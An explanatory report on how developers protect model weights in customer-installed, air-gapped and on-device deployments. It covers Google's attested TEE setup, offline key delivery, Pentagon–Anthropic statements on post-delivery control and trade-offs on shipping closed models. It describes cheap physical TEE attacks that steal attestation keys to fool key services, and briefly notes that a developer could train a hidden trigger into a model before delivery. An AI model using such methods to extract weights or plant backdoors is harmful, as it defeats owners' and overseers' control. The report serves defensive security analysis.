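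Google explains most clearly how it protects the weights in the connected version. According to Google Cloud, the customer buys a Dell server with eight Nvidia H200 graphics chips, built to an exact specification, and gives Google its identification numbers. A Google technician then visits to install the software. Gemini runs in confidential virtual machines, and a trusted execution environment (TEE) hides their memory from the rest of the server. The server has to stay online so that Google can check its attestation. If it loses contact for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines shut down until the connection returns. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* states that the setup is meant to protect both weights and prompts while the model runs. Dell adds that the model stays encrypted as it moves from the server's memory to the graphics chips.

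An air-gapped server can't contact Google for these checks. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Google Distributed Cloud supports confidential computing on CPUs and GPUs, but presents this as protection for the customer's data. In *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*, a repost of an April 2026 VentureBeat article, Cirrascale's Dave Driggers describes installing the full model on hardware that Google does not own. The weights reportedly exist only in volatile memory and vanish when the power goes off. This is probably true only of the unencrypted weights, since otherwise somebody would have to deliver the model again after every power cut. An encrypted copy presumably stays on the site, and none of these accounts explains who holds its key.

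In May 2024 Microsoft said it had put OpenAI's GPT-4 on a cloud with no internet connection for US intelligence agencies. Microsoft runs that cloud as OpenAI's partner, so using the model doesn't give an agency's staff access to the servers. The model could read files but did not learn from them, which kept secrets out of the weights.

In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for researchers at three US nuclear weapons laboratories. No public source appears to describe any encryption that would prevent Los Alamos administrators from reading the weights.

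Two smaller developers have made private installation a large part of their business. In 2025 the French company Mistral offered its Medium 3 model to customers with at least four graphics chips of their own. The same year the Canadian company Cohere launched North, a workplace AI product that can run air-gapped on as few as two graphics chips.

| Offer | Announced | Who holds the machine | What stops the customer from copying the weights |
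|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, connected | April 2025 | The customer | Encryption, attestation and a 30-minute limit without contact |
| Gemini, air-gapped | April 2025 | The customer or a hosting company | Confidential computing, with no public account of the keys |
| GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies | May 2024 | Microsoft | Microsoft runs the servers |
| OpenAI's model at Los Alamos | January 2025 | The laboratory | Apparently the agreement and the laboratory's own security |
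| Mistral's and Cohere's private installations | 2025 for the products above | The customer | Apparently the contract |

Google seems to be the only one of these developers that publicly describes encrypting its weights so that the customer can't read them. A contract may be enough for a bank, which has money to lose in court and little use for a stolen model. But a contract binds the organization, and any of its employees can still leak the file. This happened to Mistral in January 2024, when one of its models appeared online. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer. The leaked copy carried a watermark, which can help a developer trace a leak but can't undo it.

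### An air-gapped installation from delivery to destruction

An air-gapped installation starts with hardware. According to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, Google surveys the site for space, power and cooling, and a supplier ships the racks. Installers download the software from Google on a connected machine, carry it in on a portable drive and check it against a checksum, a short value calculated from the file. A checksum reveals tampering only if the correct value arrives by a route the attacker could not change, so a digital signature from the developer is safer. Google's documentation doesn't cover how the weights are encrypted or how keys and licenses work, so the later steps describe what such a system needs, not what Google does.

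The developer should encrypt the weights with a different key for each customer before copying them onto the drive. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against protecting too many copies of a model with one key. An air-gapped customer also has the encrypted file from the first day and can keep it in case the key leaks later.

The key should travel separately from the weights. One way to deliver it without a network is by courier:

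1. The installed server creates a pair of keys inside its TEE. It writes the public key P to a storage device, along with a signed statement of the software it is running.
2. The courier takes the device to the developer, who checks the statement.
3. The developer encrypts the model key K for that server, which gives C = Encrypt(P, K).
4. The courier brings C back, and the TEE uses its private key to recover K.

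C is useless to anyone who intercepts it. But if the TEE has no permanent storage, the private key disappears when the server restarts, and the courier has to make another trip. At a classified site, a security officer may also have to approve every device that leaves the building.

The alternative is to install the key service on site, in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that uses keys without revealing them. The module can check the server and release K in seconds. As with a cloud host's key service, software rules alone would not stop the customer from decrypting the weights, so the module's physical protection matters a great deal.

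Checking attestation offline is also less reliable. The checker needs the chip maker's current lists of revoked keys and outdated firmware, and on an isolated network those lists are only as current as the last delivery. If the maker revokes a key the day after a quarterly update, the checker will keep accepting it for about three months.

License expiry depends on a clock, which the customer may be able to set back. The developer can put a clock with its own battery in the security module, or limit use instead of time. For example, the module can count requests and stop at 50 million. The counter must be impossible to reset, including by restoring an old backup. The developer also has to decide how abruptly the model should stop, because a hospital or an army could be relying on it. With a 90-day license, a misused server might run for 90 days, compared with 30 minutes for a connected Gemini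 server that loses contact. Neither limit affects weights already copied in readable form.

Updates reach the site the same way the original model did. Besides new weights, they have to include the list of software versions that may no longer receive the key. A customer who doesn't install the update can keep running a version with a known flaw, so it helps to tie license renewal to updating.

When the contract ends, the developer would like the drives back, but a customer who has classified data on them will usually insist on destroying them. The two parties can agree to erase the keys first, then destroy the drives and the security module on site in front of a witness. This accounts for the copies the developer delivered, but it can't prove that nobody made another.

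### Cheap physical attacks on server TEEs

In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks that defeat server TEEs, all using a small circuit board between the processor and its memory. Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium developed one of them, Battering RAM, with colleagues in Birmingham, and the university says the board costs less than €50. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes a second attack, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University. For the third, the same team extended WireTap to newer machines. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe this work in *TEE.fail* and note that earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

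| Attack | Equipment | Memory in the server | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | DDR4, an older type | Access to protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | An Intel server's attestation key, within 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5, the newer type | Attestation keys from Intel servers, and signing keys from a protected virtual machine on an AMD server |

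WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the fact that these chips always encrypt the same value in the same memory location identically. Someone watching the memory traffic can therefore learn to recognize values without breaking the cipher. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers did not have this weakness but could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel changed the encryption so that servers could protect up to a terabyte, which large models need. The researchers say Intel has indicated that it can't fix current processors with an update.

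A stolen attestation key is more dangerous than a single leaked secret because whoever has it can sign a false statement that an unprotected machine is a genuine TEE. A key service that accepts the statement will release the key to the weights. Chuang and colleagues also passed Nvidia's attestation while running programs without TEE protection, by presenting the attestation of a graphics chip in a different computer. Their targets were mostly blockchain systems, and there appears to be no report of anyone using the three attacks to extract a commercial model's weights.

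Intel considers these physical attacks out of scope (*TEE.fail*, 2025), and AMD says it plans no mitigations for them (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Their position is reasonable for a data center whose operator guards the machines for its tenants. But on a customer's premises, the developer wants to keep out the person who has physical access.

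Schneier notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel. This is a real obstacle for a technician with a few minutes in someone else's data center, but a smaller one for a customer who has the server for years, even if Google manages the software.

Gemini's connected version seems to be exposed to this problem. Google's specification calls for an Intel Xeon Platinum 8592+ processor with DDR5 memory, and its attestation relies on SGX, Intel's older server TEE. That processor is a fifth-generation Xeon Scalable chip, a generation Intel lists as affected by TEE.fail. No one appears to have publicly reported an attack on a Gemini server, and Google may have protections that it doesn't describe.

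Chuang and colleagues suggest checking that a server is in a trusted location and giving secrets only to processors on an approved list. These precautions work against an attacker who presents a false machine from somewhere else, but not against a customer who opens the approved machine in the approved building. To guard against that customer, the developer has to rely on locked cages, seals, tamper sensors and inspections, which the customer must agree to. Without them, the developer is trusting the customer, regardless of how the product's encryption is described.

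### What Anthropic could do after delivery

The Pentagon's decision in 2026 to remove Anthropic's models from its classified networks led to unusually clear statements about a developer's control over an installed model. The Defense Department had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the outlet sued to obtain. It reports that Anthropic refused to sign a follow-up deal for classified networks unless the contract prohibited domestic spying and autonomous weapons. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk.

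The government argued that Anthropic might tamper with Claude during a war. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, answered in a court declaration that the company "does not have the access required to disable the technology" or to change the model's behavior during operations (AI News, *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War*, 2026). In April, Anthropic repeated this argument to a federal appeals court in a 96-page filing (Newsday, 2026). According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company said it had no visibility into its deployed technology and no "kill switch", and that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them.

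Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, but the department's behavior fits the claim. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command kept using Claude in the bombardment of Iran despite Hegseth's ban. That would have been reckless if officials had thought Anthropic could switch Claude off at will. The department then took months to replace Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the Pentagon official Emil Michael as saying on September 10 that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. Anthropic had also promised to help the department move smoothly to another provider.

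The developer's lack of access after delivery addresses only part of the government's concern. A developer could in principle train a hidden trigger into a model before delivery, as researchers have done with models from phone apps, and testing might not find it. In its filing, Anthropic rules out only interference after delivery, so the customer has to judge the risk of earlier tampering by testing the model and by how far it trusts the developer.

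The same isolation prevents the developer from seeing how the customer uses the model or whether someone is copying the weights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know whether Claude had played a part in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren.

A contract can give the developer another way to follow what happens, as The Intercept's records show. A February 27 amendment to OpenAI's contract places company engineers with the military to help set up and use OpenAI's system. The amendment also has a section called "System Oversight", but the government redacted all of it, so outsiders can't tell who oversees what. The released Google and xAI papers contain no such section, but this is weak evidence that those companies have no oversight, because The Intercept was still waiting for their agreements on classified networks.

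These accounts also do not explain what happened to Claude's weights. Michael's 90% figure measures work moved to other models, and a model can stay on a network long after people stop using it. The Pentagon's legal position also remained unsettled. By September, a federal judge had overturned one designation of Anthropic as a risk, but another, made under a different law, was still before the appeals court in Washington.

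Michael's lesson for customers was that the Pentagon should never have depended on a single model. In May, according to DW, the Pentagon had signed agreements for its classified networks with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Reflection, a startup that makes open models. Having several suppliers makes it easier to drop one, but it also puts several developers' weights on the same customer's networks.

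### Weights installed abroad

Installing a model in another country can count as an export. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which put US export controls specifically on model weights for the first time. It covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and it required a license for most destinations, with easier terms for companies from close allies. A common estimate of the calculations needed for training is

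C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. A model that uses 1 trillion parameters and trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about

6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶

calculations, just over the limit. The rule left out models whose weights were already public, and closed models less capable than the best public one.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the framework, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it, and told officials not to enforce it. General export controls still restrict US developers from sending technology to embargoed countries or blacklisted organizations, or for certain military uses. Individual models may also be restricted, as Claude Fable 5 reportedly was under a US order in June 2026. A developer should therefore check the rules before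 each delivery, including updates, because an update sends new weights.

Encryption makes it less obvious when the export takes place. US rules generally do not count sending a properly encrypted file as an export, but providing the means to decrypt it can be one. In an air-gapped installation, the weights may arrive weeks before the key. An export lawyer would have to advise on whether releasing the key to a TEE whose contents the customer can't read counts as giving the customer the weights. The 2025 attacks on TEEs make it harder to argue that it doesn't.

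### Using open weights instead

A customer can avoid most of these arrangements by choosing a model whose developer has published the weights. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a product announced in June 2026 for US government agencies. Palantir, which sells data software to governments, builds custom models from Nvidia's open Nemotron models. The agencies run them on isolated networks, train them further on their own data and own the resulting weights.

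Nvidia doesn't need to keep the base model secret from the customer, so the model doesn't need attested keys or an expiry date, and a cheap attack on the server's TEE doesn't threaten Nvidia's business. Publishing a model costs Nvidia less than it would cost Anthropic or OpenAI, because Nvidia also sells the chips and software that run it. The agency gets a model that no supplier can withdraw and can let independent researchers examine the base weights.

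The agency's own version still needs protection. Training on classified documents can leave parts of them in the weights, and an enemy with a copy could use it to look for inputs that mislead the model. But the agency is guarding its own secrets in its own building, so unlike a closed-model developer, it can decide who enters the room and inspect the server at any time.

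## Deciding which models to put on devices

Nvidia loses nothing if a customer copies its base models, because it has already published them. A developer with a closed model has to decide whether it could accept losing the weights. One simple argument is that putting a model on millions of consumer devices amounts to releasing it, because someone will extract the weights, copies will spread and nobody can recall them. If so, a developer should put a model on devices only if it would be willing to publish it.

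### Does shipping a model amount to releasing it?

Developers of popular models with weak protection should plan on someone extracting the weights, though it isn't certain to happen. Outsiders copied Gemini Nano while it was still in a test version of Chrome, and even a tiny chance that any one owner will extract the weights adds up across millions of owners. But Apple's 3-billion-parameter language model and Microsoft's Phi Silica have had no known leaks, and a model that ran entirely inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) would be harder still to extract.

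Whether copies of a model spread depends on who has them. A hobbyist may post the file, as happened with Gemini Nano, but a rival company or an intelligence service would probably keep it private. People also have little reason to share a model that is no better than one they can download legally. The assumption that copies will spread is the weakest part of the argument, although a spammer can do a lot of damage with a single private copy of a spam filter.

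The strongest part of the argument is that nobody can recall the copies. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by experts from many countries, a developer can't withdraw all copies of a published model or make sure that they all receive safety updates. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can open a closed model later but can't then close it again. Both sources discuss published models, but a developer can't recall a leaked file either. The developer of a device model can, however, still update the copies that ordinary customers use.

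There are four common replies to the argument:

- **Licenses still bind companies.** A business with assets to lose can't safely build a product on a stolen model. This protects sales to large customers, but it won't deter hobbyists, criminals or foreign states.
- **Compressed copies are worth less.** This is true for someone who wants to develop the model further. People who want to run a model on a phone need a compressed version anyway, and Google publishes such versions of Gemma, its family of open models. The Context's *Gemma 4's QAT weights* (2026) reports that one shrinks the smallest Gemma 4 model to 1 gigabyte of memory.
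- **Some formats are hard to reuse.** A file built for one phone's AI chip may not run anywhere else. But once somebody has written a converter, everyone can use it.
- **Delay has value.** This is the best of the four replies, but how much the delay is worth depends on how soon people can download something equally good.

Shipping a model is therefore closer to releasing it than to keeping it on a server, but the developer still has some legal rights, a way to send updates and perhaps some time.

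If putting a closed model on devices is close to releasing its weights, the dispute over open weights applies to that model too. Supporters of open weights argue that they let outsiders check a model, let defenders run it on their own machines and keep a few companies from controlling AI. Opponents answer that anyone can strip out the safeguards and that the developer can neither see misuse nor undo the release. The dispute became more heated in July 2026, when *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) complained that self-interest on all sides was keeping it shallow. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a middle course, in which how open a model is depends on how safe its developer has shown it to be. A closed model on millions of phones carries some of the risks of open weights with few of the benefits, since outside researchers have to break its protection before they can study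 it.

### How long a closed model stays ahead

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched the score of each leading open model. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. The gap grows by a day each day until a better open model appears, so any single figure depends partly on the date. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months in early 2026, using a different index.

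The gap is wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, compared the best open model with earlier closed ones. An earlier study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI tested earlier open models than Barry did, so the two results don't show whether the gap has since widened.

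All these figures describe the strongest models, which are far too big for a phone. Ergo, for example, has 1.1 trillion parameters. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis compares open models only with others in the same size class, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and its smallest class goes up to 4 billion parameters. There appears to be no published figure for how far open models of that size trail closed ones.

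To estimate lost sales, a developer should compare its model with open models that run on the same device, because customers can't replace a model on their phone with one that needs a data center. To estimate the risk of misuse, it should include open models of any size, because a criminal can rent a server to run a large one.

A rough formula for the lost sales is

Loss = v × (G − T)

where v is what it is worth per month to be the only company with the model, G is the number of months until an equally good open model appears, and T is the number of months until the weights leak. If T is greater than G, the loss is zero. The same subtraction gives an attacker's head start. If a leading closed model's weights leaked after one month, attackers would get its general abilities about two months early and its hacking abilities five or six months early.

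### A procedure for choosing

The developer should start by assuming how long the weights will stay private. For an unencrypted file, it is cautious to assume they will be public on launch day, or when public testing starts if that comes first. Ordinary encryption and obfuscation might justify assuming a few months of secrecy, if hired testers have tried and failed to extract the model. Only a model that stays entirely inside secure hardware would justify assuming a year or more. These estimates are rules of thumb.

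Next, the developer should compare the model with the best open weights expected on that date. The comparison should cover the most harmful things someone could make the model do. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers try to remove their own model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, because a skilled team can do the same and share the result with people who lack the skill. They also report that methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge have failed after further training on as few as ten unrelated examples. Leaving hazardous material out of the training data works better, since nobody can reactivate an ability the model never learned, although an attacker can still supply some of the missing information in a prompt.

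OpenAI's tests before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 are an example of such a comparison. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, so by this test, publishing it added little to what people could already download. But Tse and colleagues note that a series of small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

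The developer should then list what else the file would give away:

- private training data that the model has memorized
- safety rules, if they ship with the model
- an unusual architecture that rivals could copy
- a close relationship to a larger model, which attackers could use to prepare attacks on that model

Any of these can be a reason not to ship a model that is otherwise harmless. For example, the existence of a better open model doesn't protect a clinic's patients if the clinic's own model has memorized their records.

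The last check is whether the developer could correct a fault after release. Android Developers Blog (2026) reported in April that Gemini Nano was available on more than 140 million devices. If 95% of 140 million devices installed a fix within a month, 7 million would still have the faulty version. Updates can also cause new faults. The software engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) points out that the parts of an on-device system may arrive separately, and that an adapter made for one version of a model can give wrong answers on the next without crashing. It recommends testing all the parts together and giving them a single version number.

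An update helps most with faults that harm the device's own user, such as bad medical answers. It does little to prevent misuse, because someone who finds that the old version will help with a crime can keep a copy.

The developer can then choose among five options:

| Choice | When it makes sense | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Ship openly | People can already download something about as good, and the file reveals nothing else of value | Exclusive use |
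| Ship protected | A leak would cost money but endanger nobody, and the model will soon be out of date | Engineering time, and perhaps customers with older devices |
| Ship a weaker model | Losing the best version would be too harmful, but users need something offline | Quality |
| Split the work | Devices are usually online, and the most valuable part can stay on a server | Offline use and some privacy |
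| Keep it on servers | A single leaked copy would do lasting harm | Offline use, some privacy and the cost of the servers |

Protecting a model's weights on devices only postpones a leak, so it is a poor answer to a serious risk of misuse. For models that are risky but tolerable, Tse and colleagues recommend releasing in stages, giving access only to vetted users, or keeping the model on a server. Their example is GLM-5.3, an open model from Z.AI, the Chinese company that co-wrote the framework. Z.AI first had security partners test the model, then gave other users access through its servers, and finally published the weights. A developer of an on-device model can do the same if it keeps the weights off customers' devices until testing is finished.

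### A phone assistant with 3 billion parameters

Suppose a company has built an assistant that summarizes messages and drafts replies. At 2 bits per weight, the file takes up 0.75 gigabytes, which anyone can copy in minutes. The company expects an equally good open model of the same size in four months, and being the only one with the assistant is worth $1 million a month. (The dollar amounts in both cases are invented.)

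If the weights leak after one month, the company loses $3 million. If encryption and a hardware-bound key delay the leak until the third month, it loses $1 million, so this protection is worth up to $2 million. Even perfect protection can't save more than $4 million, the loss if the weights leaked on launch day. The company therefore shouldn't spend $5 million on a custom TEE design just to protect this model's sales.

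Misuse is a minor concern because criminals can already download much stronger models. The company should still test whether attacks developed on the assistant work on its larger server model. If they don't, and the assistant has memorized nothing private, it can ship with inexpensive protection. The company could also publish the weights if it earns its money from the phone rather than the model.

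### A fraud detector trained on private data

Now suppose a payment company has trained a small fraud detector on years of its customers' transactions. Public progress in AI does little to help rivals catch up, because they don't have the data. The company estimates that a rival would need three years to collect enough of it. If exclusive use is again worth $1 million a month, the two cases look very different:

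| Weights leak after | Loss on the assistant | Loss on the fraud detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $3 million | $35 million |
| 3 months | $1 million | $33 million |
| 24 months | None | $12 million |

Two extra months of protection save $2 million in each case, which is most of the loss on the assistant but hardly any of the loss on the fraud detector. The table probably overstates the loss on the fraud detector, because a license or trade secret law may stop an established rival from using the stolen model.

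A license won't deter criminals, and they can use the weights to find payments that the detector misses. Suppose they attempt $50 million of fraud a year and the detector blocks 80% of it. If a leak lets them reduce the share blocked to 60%, the company and its customers lose another $10 million a year, or about $830,000 a month. Retraining would help only until someone extracted the new version.

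The company should keep this model on its servers. Payments normally need a connection, so customers lose little. If checking a payment costs $0.0005, checking 200 million a year costs $100,000, far less than any of the losses above. The phone can do some of the work, such as producing a short summary of how a person types for the server to check. This also keeps some raw data off the server, although the summary may reveal something about the customer.

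The decision can be harder for a medical model, such as a skin cancer detector trained on private patient records for clinics without a reliable connection. To protect its weights, the developer could instead ship a weaker version trained only on public pictures. If 20 of every 1,000 patients have melanoma, and the weaker model finds 90% of cases while the better one finds 95%, shipping the weaker model would miss one more cancer per 1,000 patients. If tests show that the better model doesn't expose patient records, it seems right to ship it with encryption and a contract for each clinic, and accept the commercial risk. If it does expose them, the developer should retrain it before shipping.

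### Gemma and Gemini Nano

Google has reduced the harm that a leak of its newest phone model could do by publishing the model it is based on. *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* (Chou and Chang, April 2, 2026) describes Gemma 4, then a newly released open model, as the foundation of the next Gemini Nano. The faster version of Gemini Nano 4 is based on Gemma 4 E2B and the more capable version on Gemma 4 E4B, according to 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026).

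In *Want Google’s smartest Gemini features?*, Keverenge (2026) reports that Google listed the first seven phones for Gemini Nano 4 in late August. By then, the open Gemma 4 models had been available for almost five months. Someone who extracts Gemini Nano 4 therefore gains only what Google has added to Gemma 4, such as performance improvements and perhaps adapters. Google doesn't appear to have explained how much the weights themselves differ. Chrome's model may also derive from Gemma, since the Android Open Source Project (2026) calls it "Gemma-based" in a code comment.

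Google says the overlap lets developers write an app for Gemma 4 now that will work with Gemini Nano 4 later. Google also offers Gemma directly for its own phones. *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone* (Bonggolto, 2026) describes a version of Gemma 4 E2B built for the Pixel's AI chip, and *Lokales KI-Modell* (Stegmüller) gives its size as 3.11 gigabytes. An app developer who uses it has no secret base model to protect.

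Attackers can use Gemma 4, the public base of Gemini Nano 4, to prepare attacks on Gemini Nano 4 without breaking into a phone. A public base would also help them undo many of the masks that protect models split between a trusted execution environment (TEE) and an ordinary chip.

Other companies have combined the options differently. Microsoft keeps Phi Silica closed but publishes other Phi models. Apple ships closed models on its devices and sends harder requests to its servers. This allows some offline use without putting its largest model on the device. OpenAI has published gpt-oss but keeps its strongest models on servers.

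### Does a closed model on millions of devices count as released?

Safety rules often treat open and closed models differently, but closed models on devices don't fit easily into either group. Tse and colleagues define an open-weight model as one whose parameters the public can download. Chrome downloads Gemini Nano to any suitable computer that needs it, so the model fits a literal reading of this definition, even though Google hasn't permitted people to reuse the weights. A safety framework that covers device models should specify whether "open" means that people have permission to use the weights or that they can obtain them in practice.

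California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, has the same problem. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, defines "deploy" as making a model available to someone else to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Shipping a closed model on phones clearly counts. A developer that deploys a new frontier model has to publish a report on it, whether the model runs on phones or servers.

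The security requirement is less clear. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework that includes how they secure "unreleased model weights". The act doesn't define "unreleased". It could mean that the developer hasn't published the weights, in which case the framework should cover copies of a closed model on phones. But the act also requires developers to report each new model's "release date", which suggests that a release may simply be a launch. On that reading, the requirement would end at launch even for a model that never leaves the developer's servers, which would be strange for a rule about preventing theft. The first reading therefore seems more likely, but a court could disagree.

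The question hardly matters for today's phone models, because the act covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Using the standard estimate, a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens needs about

6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²³

calculations, nearly 280 times below the limit. There is one possible exception. The act adds the original training to any later changes the developer makes to an existing model, so a phone model that a company produced by cutting down a frontier model might count. It's less clear that this would apply to a small model trained from scratch on a larger one's answers.

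The act matters more for a frontier model on a customer's own servers. Unauthorized access to weights is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury, and the developer then has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If someone copied the model's weights and posted them online, the theft alone would not qualify. A customer or regulator who wants to know about a leak before anyone gets hurt would need a separate agreement requiring the developer to report it.
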